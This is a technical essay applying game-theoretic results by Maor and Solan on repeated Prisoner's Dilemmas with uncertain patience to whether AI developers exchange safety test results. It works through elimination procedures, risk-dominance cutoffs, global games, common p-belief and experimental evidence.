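Experiments have tested the lowest level of this reasoning. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) had subjects play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round, and asked them in each round how likely the other person was to cooperate. Subjects' opening beliefs differed considerably, and most chose strategies that were optimal or nearly optimal given what they believed. Those who cooperated in the first round against a defector lowered their estimate by more than 40 percentage points on average. Beliefs were generally accurate,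 though slightly too pessimistic early in the game, and still differed between subjects after much practice. In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) asked about the other person's whole strategy instead of the next move, and also found that beliefs strongly predicted cooperation.

This supports the idea that people compare their confidence with the stakes before they cooperate. But Aoyagi and colleagues deliberately did not ask subjects what they thought about one another's beliefs, so we can't learn from their results how many levels of belief about belief people consider. If developers stop after one or two levels, the full theory will overstate how far doubt spreads.

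### Finding the largest cooperation events

Maor and Solan give a procedure for finding the most cooperation that a given set of beliefs can support:

1. Start with every type of developer whose λ is at least 1/3. A type here is a discount factor together with the beliefs that go with it.
2. Remove each type that gives less than its threshold probability to the rival being among the types still on the list.
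3. Repeat with the shorter list until nothing more drops out, or without end if necessary.

The types that are never removed form the largest cooperation events. They satisfy the confidence condition by construction. They also satisfy the doubt condition, because any other type confident enough to cooperate with them would not have been removed. These events are the largest because, in any pair of cooperation events, each type is confident that its rival belongs to the matching event, so no type in either event is ever removed.

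Maor also expresses the result as a rule for players. A player who f-believes that it is common f-belief that both discount factors are at least 1/3 plays grim trigger, and otherwise always defects. It is an equilibrium for both players to follow this rule, and no other equilibrium of this kind has them cooperating in more states.

Sometimes the list is empty after one step. In an example from the thesis, λ can be only 1/4 or 2/5. A developer at 2/5 has a threshold of (3/5)/(4/5) = 3/4. (The thesis has 1/4 here, which is a misprint.) If it thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that its rival is the impatient type, it drops out. Both developers reason this way, so nobody is left. Two developers with λ = 2/5 would then never cooperate, even though both are above 1/3, and even if each thought the other was 70% likely to be patient.

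In another of Maor's examples, the procedure never stops. Each developer thinks that its rival's λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever its own λ is. Suppose that, at some step, the types with λ of at least x are still on the list. The chance that the rival is among them is 1 − x. A developer stays if (1 − λ)/(2λ) ≤ 1 − x, which rearranges to

λ ≥ 1/(3 − 2x).

So each step replaces the old cutoff x with 1/(3 − 2x).

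| Step | Lowest λ still on the list | Chance that the rival is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 1 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| 2 | 7/15 ≈ 0.467 | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 |
| 3 | 15/31 ≈ 0.484 | 16/31 ≈ 0.516 |
| 4 | 31/63 ≈ 0.492 | 32/63 ≈ 0.508 |
| Limit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A developer with λ = 0.45 has a threshold of about 0.61. It would cooperate if every rival above 1/3 did, since the chance of meeting one is 0.667. But rivals between 1/3 and 3/7 have thresholds above 0.667, so they won't cooperate. Without them the chance is only 0.571, so the developer at 0.45 drops out too. This contributes to a developer at 0.48, whose threshold is about 0.54, dropping out at the third step. The cutoff keeps getting closer to 1/2 but never passes it, because a developer at exactly 1/2 needs a probability of 1/2, and half of all possible rivals are at least as patient as it is.

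If discount factors really are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both developers are above 1/3 in 4/9 of all pairs (about 44%), and all of these pairs could cooperate under full information. With private discount factors, both cooperate only if both are above 1/2, which happens in 25% of pairs. Uncertainty therefore prevents just under half (7/16) of the possible cooperation. In another 50% of all pairs, one developer cooperates in the opening round and the other does not.

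Much of this comes from the least patient rivals, which would never cooperate anyway. If both developers could rule out any λ below some number a, and thought all values from a to 1 equally likely, the same calculation would give a final cutoff of (1 − a)/2, as long as a is no more than 1/3. Ruling out values below 1/4 lowers the cutoff from 1/2 to 3/8. Ruling out values below 1/3 lowers it to 1/3, and no cooperation is lost. A developer doesn't need to know exactly how patient its rival is, but it helps a great deal if both can rule out the least patient rivals and each knows that the other does too.

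### The same beliefs can support more or less cooperation

The procedure finds the largest cooperation events, but the developers may settle on smaller ones. In an example from Maor and Solan's article, λ can be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and each developer thinks the three values equally likely for its rival. The threshold is 3/2 when λ is 1/4, 1/2 when λ is 1/2, and 1/6 when λ is 3/4.

In one equilibrium, developers with λ of 1/2 or 3/4 cooperate. Each expects its rival to cooperate with probability 2/3, which is more than either needs in order to cooperate, and both developers cooperate in 4/9 of pairs. In another equilibrium, only developers at 3/4 cooperate. The probability that a rival cooperates is then 1/3, which is enough for a developer at 3/4 but too low for one at 1/2, and both developers cooperate in 1/9 of pairs. In a third equilibrium, nobody cooperates. The developers' patience and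 their beliefs about each other's patience are the same in all three equilibria, but they have different expectations about how a rival with a given level of patience will behave.

Every type does better in the more cooperative equilibrium. A developer at 3/4 can expect a total of 9 instead of 6, and one at 1/2 can expect about 4.3 instead of 3. Even a developer at 1/4, which always defects, gains because it has more cooperators to exploit in the opening round. Maor and Solan suggest that players could agree on the largest cooperation events by talking beforehand or using a mediator.

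Experiments give some support to this suggestion. Vespa and colleagues studied a game in which cooperation after the opening round was below 1%. When subjects could exchange free-form messages before playing, it rose to 80%. When the chance of another round was changed so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, messages did not lead to lasting cooperation. Talking helped subjects choose a good equilibrium when one was securely available, but they did not need to persuade anyone of their patience, because everyone knew the chance of another round. An AI developer that announces a long planning horizon is harder to believe, because an impatient developer would benefit from making the same announcement.

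More optimistic beliefs can remove the less cooperative equilibrium. Maor and Solan change the example so that each developer with λ of at least 1/2 is sure that its rival is at least as patient as itself. A developer at 1/2 assigns a probability of 2/3 to its rival being at 3/4. If developers at 3/4 cooperate, a developer at 1/2 is then too confident to stay out, so the doubt condition fails. The only equilibria left within this menu of strategies are the one in which both patient types cooperate and the one in which nobody does.

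Mismatched beliefs can also do the opposite and exclude the most patient developers. Suppose a developer at 3/4 is certain that its rival is at 1/4, one at 1/4 is certain that its rival is at 3/4, and one at 1/2 is certain that its rival is also at 1/2. Developers at 3/4 drop out at the first step because they are sure their rival will defect. Those at 1/2 remain, so two of them cooperate. Two developers at 3/4 defect forever, although each would have cooperated if it had seen even a one-in-six chance that its rival would too.

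The harm here comes from false beliefs. If a developer at 3/4 really does face one at 1/4, it is right to defect, and full information would have led to the same result. Cooperation is lost when the rival is at 1/2 or 3/4. A rival at 1/2 cooperates in the opening round, which shows the patient developer that it misjudged the rival. But the patient developer has already defected by then, and the rival's grim trigger rules out later cooperation.

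## Why approximate knowledge of a rival's patience is not enough

False beliefs can stop patient developers from cooperating, and closer estimates of each other's λ may not solve the problem. Maor and Solan give an example in which two developers, however close their estimates are, still fail to cooperate in a non-negligible share of the cases where full information would let them.

### When each knows the other's patience almost exactly

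In Example 5.5 of Maor and Solan's article, each player knows its own λ and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere within a small distance, ε, of its own. With ε = 0.01, a developer with λ = 0.45 is sure that its rival's λ lies between 0.44 and 0.46. If both developers have λ = 0.45, each is sure that both are well above the full-information threshold of 1/3, yet both defect forever.

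The elimination procedure shows why. It begins with every developer at or above 1/3. A developer at exactly 1/3 has to be certain that its rival will cooperate, but half of its possible rivals are below 1/3, so it can give cooperation a probability of only 1/2. It drops out, and so do developers slightly above it. In general, if everyone at x or above is still on the list, a developer whose λ is within ε of x gives its rival a probability of

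1/2 + (λ − x)/(2ε)

of being on the list too. It stays only if this is at least its belief threshold, (1 − λ)/(2λ).

Take ε = 0.05. A developer at 0.35 gives a probability of 0.67 and needs 0.93, so it drops out. One at 0.37 gives 0.87 and needs 0.85, so it stays. The first step removes everyone below about 0.369, which leaves the developer at 0.37 almost at the bottom of the list. Nearly half of its possible rivals have now dropped out. Its probability falls to 0.51, and it goes at the second step. Repeating the calculation gives these cutoffs:

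| Step | Lowest λ on the list, ε = 0.05 | Lowest λ on the list, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The process ends at 1/2 for the same reason as in the earlier example, where a rival's λ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Maor and Solan prove that it cannot end sooner. For any chosen λ below 1/2, the belief threshold exceeds 1/2 by some margin, m. A developer less than 2εm above the current cutoff thinks the probability that its rival is also above the cutoff is less than 1/2 + m, which is too low. Each step therefore raises the cutoff by at least 2εm until it passes the chosen λ. A smaller ε makes the steps shorter, but the cutoff still reaches 1/2 because the number of steps is unlimited.

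This can also be described in terms of beliefs about beliefs. With ε = 0.01, Developer A, whose λ is 0.45, is certain that Developer B's is above 0.44, certain that B is certain that A's is above 0.43, and so on. Each further level lowers the bound by 0.01, so it stays above the threshold of 1/3 for eleven levels but falls to 0.33 at the twelfth. Common knowledge that both exceed 1/3 would require certainty at every level, so the developers lack it even though each knows the other's λ to within 0.01.

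More precise knowledge of a rival's patience makes no difference only if developers carry their reasoning to its end, as equilibrium requires. If they stopped after two steps, precision would help, because the narrower range would leave more developers cooperating.

### What is lost and what survives

With only approximate knowledge, cooperation disappears when both developers' discount factors are between 1/3 and 1/2. Each developer then gets a payoff of 1 in every round instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating. If discount factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rivals were always closely matched, full information would allow cooperation in about two thirds of pairs. Approximate knowledge would allow it in about half, which is a quarter fewer pairs.

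A developer more than ε above the cutoff of 1/2 is certain that its rival is above it too, so they cooperate from the opening round, as they would under full information. One developer cooperates alone only when the two are on opposite sides of 1/2 and less than ε apart. In the earlier example, this happened in half of all pairs. Close knowledge therefore prevents most of these mistakes in this game, but it doesn't make any more developers willing to cooperate.

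The result does not need every value in the range to be equally likely. Maor and Solan point out that it holds for any belief centred evenly on the player's own λ, provided that no single value has a positive probability of its own. What matters is how likely a developer at the cutoff thinks it is that its rival is at least as patient as itself. Call this probability r. Setting (1 − λ)/(2λ) equal to r gives a cutoff of

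1/(1 + 2r).

With r = 1/2, the cutoff is 1/2. If each developer thinks its rival is probably more patient than itself, so that r = 3/4, the cutoff falls to 0.4. If each thinks its rival is probably less patient, so that r = 1/4, it rises to 2/3. The cutoff is 1/3 only at r = 1, when each is sure that its rival is at least as patient as itself. The formula does not include ε, so two developers could halve the error in their estimates of each other's patience and cooperate no more than before. A slight change in how likely each thinks it is that its rival is more patient could make a considerable difference.

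### Developers that ignore small gains

A developer just below the cutoff has little to gain by defecting. If it ignored small gains, perhaps because changing its policy takes effort, would cooperation survive down to 1/3?

Game theorists study this with approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some slack, s, by changing its strategy. A developer will then cooperate as long as the expected loss from doing so is no more than s. In Maor's thesis, this subtracts s from the numerator of the belief threshold, which in the running example becomes

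(1 − s)(1 − λ)/(2λ).

A developer at the cutoff still gives its rival a probability of 1/2. Setting the new threshold equal to 1/2 gives (1 − s)(1 − λ) = λ, and so

λ = (1 − s)/(2 − s).

The thesis gives (1 − s)/2 instead, because it sets the threshold equal to 1 − λ. That is the right probability when a rival's λ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, but not when it is known to within ε. With s = 0.2, the correct cutoff is 0.444, while the thesis's formula gives 0.4. The formula would be right if s were measured against average payoffs per round instead of total payoffs. Maor mentions this alternative in a footnote but does not use it here.

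The error does not affect the conclusion. A small slack lowers the cutoff a little, and the cutoff still doesn't depend on ε. To bring it down to 1/3, s would have to be 1/2, which is half of what a developer loses by cooperating alone. Even that comparison overstates how much slack helps the approximate case, because slack also lowers the threshold for developers that know each other's λ exactly. Their threshold becomes (1 − s)/(3 − s). When s is 0.2, this is 0.286, and the gap between the two cases shrinks only from 0.167 to 0.159.

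### The loss from cooperating alone sets the size of the gap

Maor and Solan work out the example only for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their formula (7) gives the belief threshold for other games, however, and setting it equal to 1/2 extends the example to any Prisoner's Dilemma. The extension is not in the article or the thesis. The threshold is 1/2 when the gain from successful cooperation equals the loss from cooperating alone:

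R/(1 − λ) − T − λP/(1 − λ) = P − S.

Multiplying by 1 − λ and collecting the terms in λ gives

λ = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The full-information threshold was (T − R)/(T − P). The new formula adds P − S, the loss from cooperating alone, to both the numerator and the denominator. The larger this loss is, the closer the cutoff comes to 1. Keeping T, R and P at 4, 3 and 1 gives:

| S | Loss from cooperating alone | Full-information threshold | Cutoff with approximate knowledge |
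|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −5 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

As S approaches P, the cutoff falls to 1/3 and the gap closes. With S at −2, two developers at λ = 0.6 that know each other's λ almost exactly would not exchange tests, because 0.6 is below the cutoff of 0.67. Learning still more about each other's horizons would not change their decision, but an agreement that raised S to 0 could.

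Approximate knowledge does have some value, which is easier to see when the loss is larger. With S at −2, the belief threshold is 3(1 − λ)/2. Suppose a rival's λ could be anywhere between 0 and 1 and everyone at x or above is on the list. The chance that the rival is on the list is 1 − x, but a developer at x needs one and a half times that to cooperate. The developer at the bottom of the list therefore always drops out, and in the end nobody cooperates. Approximate knowledge would let all developers above 2/3 cooperate. The two kinds of belief gave the same cutoff of 1/2 in the running example only because of its particular payoffs.

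### Risk dominance and global games

Economists had already derived the same formula in a different way. A game can have several equilibria, and in 1988 Harsanyi and Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to decide which one the players will choose. In a symmetric game with two strategies, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its strategy is the best reply to a player who is equally likely to use either strategy. If the two strategies are grim trigger and always defecting, cooperation is risk dominant when the belief threshold is at most 1/2. The same condition determines the cutoff in the noisy example.

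Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, objected that standard models of collusion and informal contracts ignore what a player gets when the other cheats. They found that for many combinations of payoffs and patience, defection risk dominates every cooperative equilibrium. A milder strategy than grim trigger would not help. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports that Blonski and Spagnolo also showed grim trigger to be the least risky cooperative strategy against a player who always defects, so if defection risk dominates grim trigger, it also risk dominates the other cooperative strategies.

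*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) starts instead from axioms, general conditions that a rule for choosing among equilibria should satisfy. These axioms lead to a single rule, whose critical discount factor is strictly higher than the standard one.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) gives a reason for a player to act as if its rival were equally likely to cooperate or not. In a global game, chance selects the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. The paper proves that in games with two players and two actions, as the error approaches zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice. Maor and Solan's example works in much the same way. The players closest to those who would never cooperate rule out cooperating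 first, then the players next to them do the same. A player at the boundary where this process stops thinks its rival is equally likely to be on either side.

In Maor and Solan's game, no developer is patient enough to cooperate with a rival that is sure to defect. Nothing therefore forces even the most patient developers to start cooperating, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are. Noise rules out cooperation below 1/2 but does not guarantee it above that level.

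If some patient developers do cooperate, however, cooperation spreads to less patient ones. Suppose that developers cooperate only if λ is above 0.8. A developer at 0.799 believes its rival will cooperate with probability nearly 1/2. It needs a probability of only about 0.13 to make cooperating worthwhile, so it cooperates too, and the same argument then applies to those below it. In any equilibrium where both developers use the same cutoff, either everyone at 1/2 or above cooperates or nobody does. Approximate knowledge thus rules out the kind of partial cooperation found in the earlier example with three values of λ, where developers at 3/4 could cooperate while those at 1/2 did not.

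The probability of 1/2 also depends on what else the players know. Lecture slides on global games from MIT OpenCourseWare analyse a model in which each player combines a shared prior estimate with a private signal. If the private signals become very precise while the shared estimate stays vague, the players choose the risk-dominant action. If both become precise together in the right proportion, the cutoff can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the shared estimate. AI developers might form a shared estimate from public evidence about how far ahead such companies usually plan. A developer at the cutoff would then no longer see its own λ as the best guess of its rival's, and r could be well above or below 1/2.

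With more players or more actions, precise signals still lead to a single outcome in a broad class of games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) shows that this outcome may then depend on fine details of the errors in the signals, so the simple formula for two developers may not apply to five.

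Some small departures from full information damage cooperation even more. Maor and Solan cite a 2007 theorem by Weinstein and Yildiz, which treats two situations as close if the players' beliefs in them nearly match up to any given level of beliefs about beliefs, even if they differ at higher levels. Some situations arbitrarily close to full information in this sense leave no player able to justify conditional grim trigger by any reasonable expectation about the other. The effect of slight uncertainty on cooperation therefore depends on how closeness to full information is measured.

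### Whether people cooperate above the cutoff

Experiments can test the formula's prediction. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, 266 New York University undergraduates played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money in 18 sessions. Each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six treatments. The last two columns show how often subjects cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games.

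| R | Full-information threshold | Risk-dominance cutoff | Cooperation at λ = 1/2 | Cooperation at λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

In two treatments, one with R = 40 and λ = 1/2 and the other with R = 32 and λ = 3/4, λ lay between the threshold and the cutoff. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both, but subjects cooperated in the first round only 19% and 26% of the time, respectively.

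The gap in cooperation grew as subjects gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began in a subject's first ten rounds of play with games that began in rounds 111 to 120. Cooperation fell from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was risk dominant. But in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, subjects cooperated less in their last game than in their first.

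The pooled data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey, which include this experiment, show the same pattern across 32 treatments. In their seventh repeated game, 56% of subjects opened with cooperation where it was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63% and 20%. Among these experienced subjects, each increase of 0.1 in λ above the cutoff was associated with about 17 percentage points more cooperation, while below the cutoff a higher λ had no statistically clear effect. This suggests that patience begins to matter at the cutoff and that cooperation rises gradually above it.

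Some of the treatments isolate the effect of S. Blonski and colleagues ran two whose payoffs, converted to the scale of the running example, are 4, 3, 1 and −6. The full-information threshold is still 1/3, but the cutoff is 0.8. In the survey's data for the seventh game, 5% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when λ was 0.75, and about 30% did when it was 0.875. In other treatments, T was 5 on the same scale and λ was 0.75. Between 40% and 59% cooperated when S was between −1 and 0.5, and nobody did when Blonski and colleagues set S at −15. These extreme treatments had only 20 subjects each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But subjects clearly cooperated less at a much lower S, which a theory that leaves out S could not explain.

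Researchers disagree about why the cutoff works. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, agreed that subjects predictably cooperate above Blonski and colleagues' cutoff, but attributed this to a robust equilibrium that exists above it. In that equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and otherwise choose at random. If Breitmoser is right, the experiments support the formula but do not show that people reason from a 50% chance of being let down.

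When actions sometimes go wrong, the result also seems to depend on using the right cooperative strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues studied such a game in 2012 and did not find that the risk dominance of tit-for-tat determined cooperation. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the data with a related strategy they called Payback, which can be part of an equilibrium, and found that its risk dominance could explain when subjects cooperated. This supports the general idea, but it makes the cutoff depend on which strategy the analyst considers.

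Players who can talk before they play may need a different cutoff. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derived a critical discount factor for that case and found it useful for predicting cooperation in laboratory experiments. Predictions based on this discount factor differ from those of both the full-information threshold and the risk-dominance cutoff. AI developers can talk before they exchange tests, so laboratory results for strangers who could not communicate may not be the best guide to how developers will behave.

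Subjects in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments knew their rival's patience, yet they seldom cooperated when it was between the threshold and the cutoff. Two developers in that range might therefore fail to cooperate even if each knew the other's λ exactly. If so, comparing the noisy case with the most cooperative equilibrium under full information overstates how much cooperation the noise prevents.

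## When cooperation does stay close to the full-information case

Knowing a rival's λ to within 0.01 did not help developers with a λ below 1/2 to cooperate. Other small departures from common knowledge reduce cooperation much less, even when the developers know less about each other. The outcome depends on how uncertainty is distributed across what each developer believes about the other's λ, what it believes the other believes, and so on.

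### Certainty for a while, or a little doubt at every level

There are two slightly weaker forms of common knowledge, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls "almost-common" knowledge and common "almost-knowledge". In the first, both developers know for certain that both are patient, both know that both know, and so on, but only up to some level. In the second, the series is endless but allows a small doubt at each level.

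Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 shows what can go wrong when the series stops. Oyama's lecture slides, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015), give a version that fits two developers. Developer B is certainly patient, and Developer A is impatient with a small probability ε. If A is patient, its computer e-mails B's computer, which confirms receipt. A's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message is lost with probability ε, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

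Suppose ε is 0.01 and a patient developer has λ = 0.45, so that it cooperates only if it thinks the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.61. If B hears nothing, either A is impatient (probability 0.01) or A is patient and its first message was lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). B therefore thinks the probability that A is patient is just under 1/2, and defects. If A has sent one message and heard nothing back, it is slightly more likely that A's message was lost than that B's reply was. A therefore thinks B probably heard nothing and will defect, so A defects too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so two patient developers still defect after their computers have exchanged twenty confirmations, even though they have many levels of knowledge that both are patient.

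*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) took the other approach, using common p-belief. According to the summary of their result in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020), people behave approximately as they would under common knowledge when p is close to 1, but not when the series of knowledge about each other's knowledge merely stops at a high level. In the e-mail game, A's patience is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, however many messages arrive.

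### Two definitions of almost complete information

Maor and Solan use common p-belief to define almost complete information in two ways. In both, ε is now the amount of doubt allowed, not the width of a range.

Under the "most cases" definition, the true discount factors are common (1−ε)-belief with probability at least 1−δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, in at least 90% of cases each developer is at least 95% sure of both discount factors, at least 95% sure that both are this sure, and so on. The definition does not restrict their beliefs in the remaining cases. It also assumes a common prior, so both developers start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since.

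Under the "every case" definition, each developer must be at least 1−ε sure, in every state of the world, that some pair of discount factors is common (1−ε)-belief. A developer may be wrong about which pair it is, but it never seriously doubts that the two of them agree.

| | Most cases (Definition 6.5) | Every case (Definition 6.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Games covered | Two actions per player | Any finite number of actions |
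| Result | Proposition 6.6 | Propositions 6.8 and 6.9 |
| Probability that cooperation fails where full information would allow it | Below δ | Below 3ε, given a common prior and a finite or countable number of possible pairs |
| Kind of equilibrium | Approximate | Approximate |

The equilibria are approximate, so the results assume that developers ignore gains up to some slack s. In Proposition 6.6, a slack of 2ε times the loss from cooperating alone is enough, which is 2ε in the running example. For a developer at λ = 1/3, this slack lowers the probability needed to cooperate from 1 to 1−2ε. Under common (1−ε)-belief, the developer's probability is above 1−2ε at every level, so the elimination procedure never removes the developer.

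In the running example, only developers barely above 1/3 need this slack. Without any slack, a developer is content with a probability of 1−ε if (1−λ)/(2λ) is no more than 1−ε, which rearranges to

λ ≥ 1/(3 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.05, the cutoff rises from 0.333 to 0.345, whereas in the narrow-range example it jumped to 0.5. Whenever it is common 0.95-belief that both developers are at or above 0.345, they can cooperate in an exact equilibrium. The article does not state this result, but it follows from Theorem 3.2.

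Proposition 6.6 also improves on the general theorem of Monderer and Samet. That theorem guarantees an approximate equilibrium that matches the full-information one in most cases, but it does not specify what players do in the rest. The theorem also requires a slack of more than 4ε times the largest total payoff in the game. If λ can be as high as 0.9, that total is 40, so the slack must exceed 160ε, compared with 2ε in Proposition 6.6. With ε = 0.05, 160ε is 8, which is eight times what a developer loses by cooperating alone.

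Proposition 6.8 covers larger games and does not assume a common prior. A developer cooperates if it assigns probability at least 1−ε to there being common (1−ε)-belief that both are patient enough. Every developer that cooperates thinks its rival will cooperate with probability at least 1−ε, and every developer that defects thinks this probability is less than ε. Since no developer's estimate falls between ε and 1−ε, small changes in the belief thresholds make little difference.

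The 3ε bound in Proposition 6.9 does not cover discount factors that vary continuously. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proposes a related measure of approximate common knowledge for arbitrary probability spaces, and suggests that this measure could help extend results about common p-belief to games with infinitely many types.

### Cooperation with a signal that is sometimes wrong

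Maor illustrates the "every case" definition with an example in his thesis. Each developer is either patient or impatient, and the four possible pairs are equally likely. Each developer knows its own type and receives a signal about the other's. Both signals are correct with probability 1−ε. The other three outcomes, in which only the first developer's signal is wrong, only the second's is wrong, or both are wrong, each have probability ε/3.

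The thesis uses a game with a third action, but the same strategy works in the running example. Suppose λ is 0.4 for a patient developer and 0.25 for an impatient one, and ε = 0.06. A developer cooperates if it is patient and its signal indicates that its rival is patient too.

| Developer | Signal about the rival | Probability that the rival cooperates | Probability needed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
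| Patient | Patient | 0.94 | 0.75 | Cooperate |
| Patient | Impatient | 0.02 | 0.75 | Defect |
| Impatient | Either | 0.02 | 1.5 | Defect |

Every developer's choice is best given its beliefs, so this is an exact equilibrium, a stronger result than the propositions guarantee. When both developers are patient, both cooperate 94% of the time, only one cooperates 4% of the time, and neither cooperates 2% of the time. Cooperation therefore fails in a fraction ε = 6% of the cases where full information would allow it. Both developers are patient in only a quarter of all cases, so the overall loss is ε/4, or 1.5%. The thesis gives the overall loss as ε, but that is the loss when both are patient. Proposition 6.9 allows a loss of up to 18%.

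### Why a shared estimate matters more than a precise one

These developers know little about each other, since the signal has only two values and is wrong 4% of the time. Yet two developers with λ = 0.4 usually cooperate. In the narrow-range example, two developers with λ = 0.4 never did, even though they knew each other's λ to within 0.01.

A developer with a favourable signal is nearly sure that its rival has one too, and no types lie between 0.25 and 0.4, so there is no doubt about who counts as patient. In the narrow-range example, the two estimates are precise but do not give the developers a lower bound that both can rely on.

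An accurate public report could provide that bound. Suppose two developers are at 0.45, each is sure the other is between 0.44 and 0.46, and someone, perhaps a standards body, publishes a report that both are at 0.4 or above. Neither developer learns anything about its rival's patience, since each already knew the other was above 0.44. But each is now sure that the other is sure of the 0.4 bound, and so on at every level. Even a developer at exactly 0.4, which needs a probability of 0.75, would be certain that its rival is on the list, so nobody drops out and the two developers can cooperate. Reducing the margin of error in their private estimates from 0.01 to 0.001 would not have achieved this.

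If the developers had no other information about each other, the report would not have to be fully reliable. A developer at 0.4 could cooperate if it thought the report was at least 75% likely to be right about its rival, and more patient developers could cooperate at a lower probability.

Kajii and Morris give a more general example of how small private errors prevent shared belief. Two people each observe a number on a circular scale, and their numbers differ by no more than a small error. With no error, every event is common p-belief whenever it occurs. But if an event excludes some stretch of the scale, however short, then for any p above 1/2 it is never common p-belief once the error is positive but small enough. In the running example, the developers that need a probability above 1/2 are those with λ below 1/2, the same developers that cannot cooperate under approximate knowledge.

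### Partial disclosure as a third action

So far, a developer has either run the tests and shared the results or done neither. It might instead test selectively or disclose only some of its findings. Maor and Solan study a game with a third action that can represent this. The third action yields a payoff of a > 4 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. Partial disclosure might have these payoffs if a developer that appears to take part gets its rival's findings and good publicity, but wastes its effort if the rival does nothing.

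Partial disclosure, the third action, is now the best way to betray a cooperator, so the full-information threshold rises to (a − 3)/(a − 1). Developers that were meant to defect openly may also prefer it. Compared with open defection, partial disclosure earns a − 4 more if the rival cooperates and 1 less if it does not, so it is better whenever the probability of cooperation is above 1/(a − 3). Impatient developers therefore defect openly in equilibrium only if they believe this probability is at most 1/(a − 3).

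In Example 6.3 of the article, a is 6 and each λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The full-information threshold is 0.6, so 16% of pairs could cooperate. If everyone at 0.6 or above cooperates, the chance of meeting a cooperator is 0.4, which is high enough for all of them to cooperate. But that chance is also above 1/3, so an impatient developer does better with partial disclosure (expected first-round payoff 2.4) than with open defection (2.2).

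Limiting cooperation to more patient developers does not help. The cutoff would have to be at least 2/3 to remove the temptation. At a cutoff of 2/3, the other developer cooperates with probability 0.33. A developer just below the cutoff needs that probability to be only about 0.25, so it would want to cooperate as well. The same problem arises at any higher cutoff, and Maor and Solan prove that the only equilibrium in conditional grim trigger strategies is one where nobody cooperates.

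In Example 6.4, a is 5, and λ is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability. With full information, developers with λ of 1/2 or 3/4 could cooperate with each other, so 4/9 of pairs would cooperate. If the same developers tried to cooperate without knowing each other's λ, a developer with λ of 1/4 would have a 2/3 chance of meeting a cooperator and would choose partial disclosure. If only developers with λ of 3/4 cooperate, that chance falls to 1/3 and the equilibrium holds, but only 1/9 of pairs cooperate.

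An example in Maor's thesis shows why larger games need the "every case" definition. It uses the same signals as before, with a = 5, but impatient developers are now very rare. Suppose that patient developers have λ = 0.6, impatient ones have λ = 0.25, ε is 0.06, and both developers are patient in 99.9% of cases. The true discount factors are then common 0.94-belief in at least 99.9% of cases, so information is almost complete under the "most cases" definition. Yet no equilibrium in conditional grim trigger strategies has any cooperation:

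- An impatient developer with a favourable signal is 94% sure that its rival is patient and has an unfavourable signal. If patient developers cooperated despite an unfavourable signal, this impatient developer would exploit them through partial disclosure. They must therefore defect.
- A patient developer with an unfavourable signal doesn't believe it, because wrong signals are far more common than impatient rivals. It thinks its rival is almost certainly patient and has about an even chance of having received a favourable signal. If patient developers with favourable signals cooperate, it therefore wants to cooperate too, since it needs a probability of only 1/3.

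These requirements contradict each other. The thesis places the final contradiction among developers that cooperate, but the probabilities show that it arises among patient developers that are meant to defect. With only two actions available, patient developers could ignore their signals and cooperate in all of the 99.9% of cases. The "every case" definition excludes this example because the impatient developer is nearly sure that its rival is mistaken about it, and so doesn't believe that any pair of discount factors is common belief.

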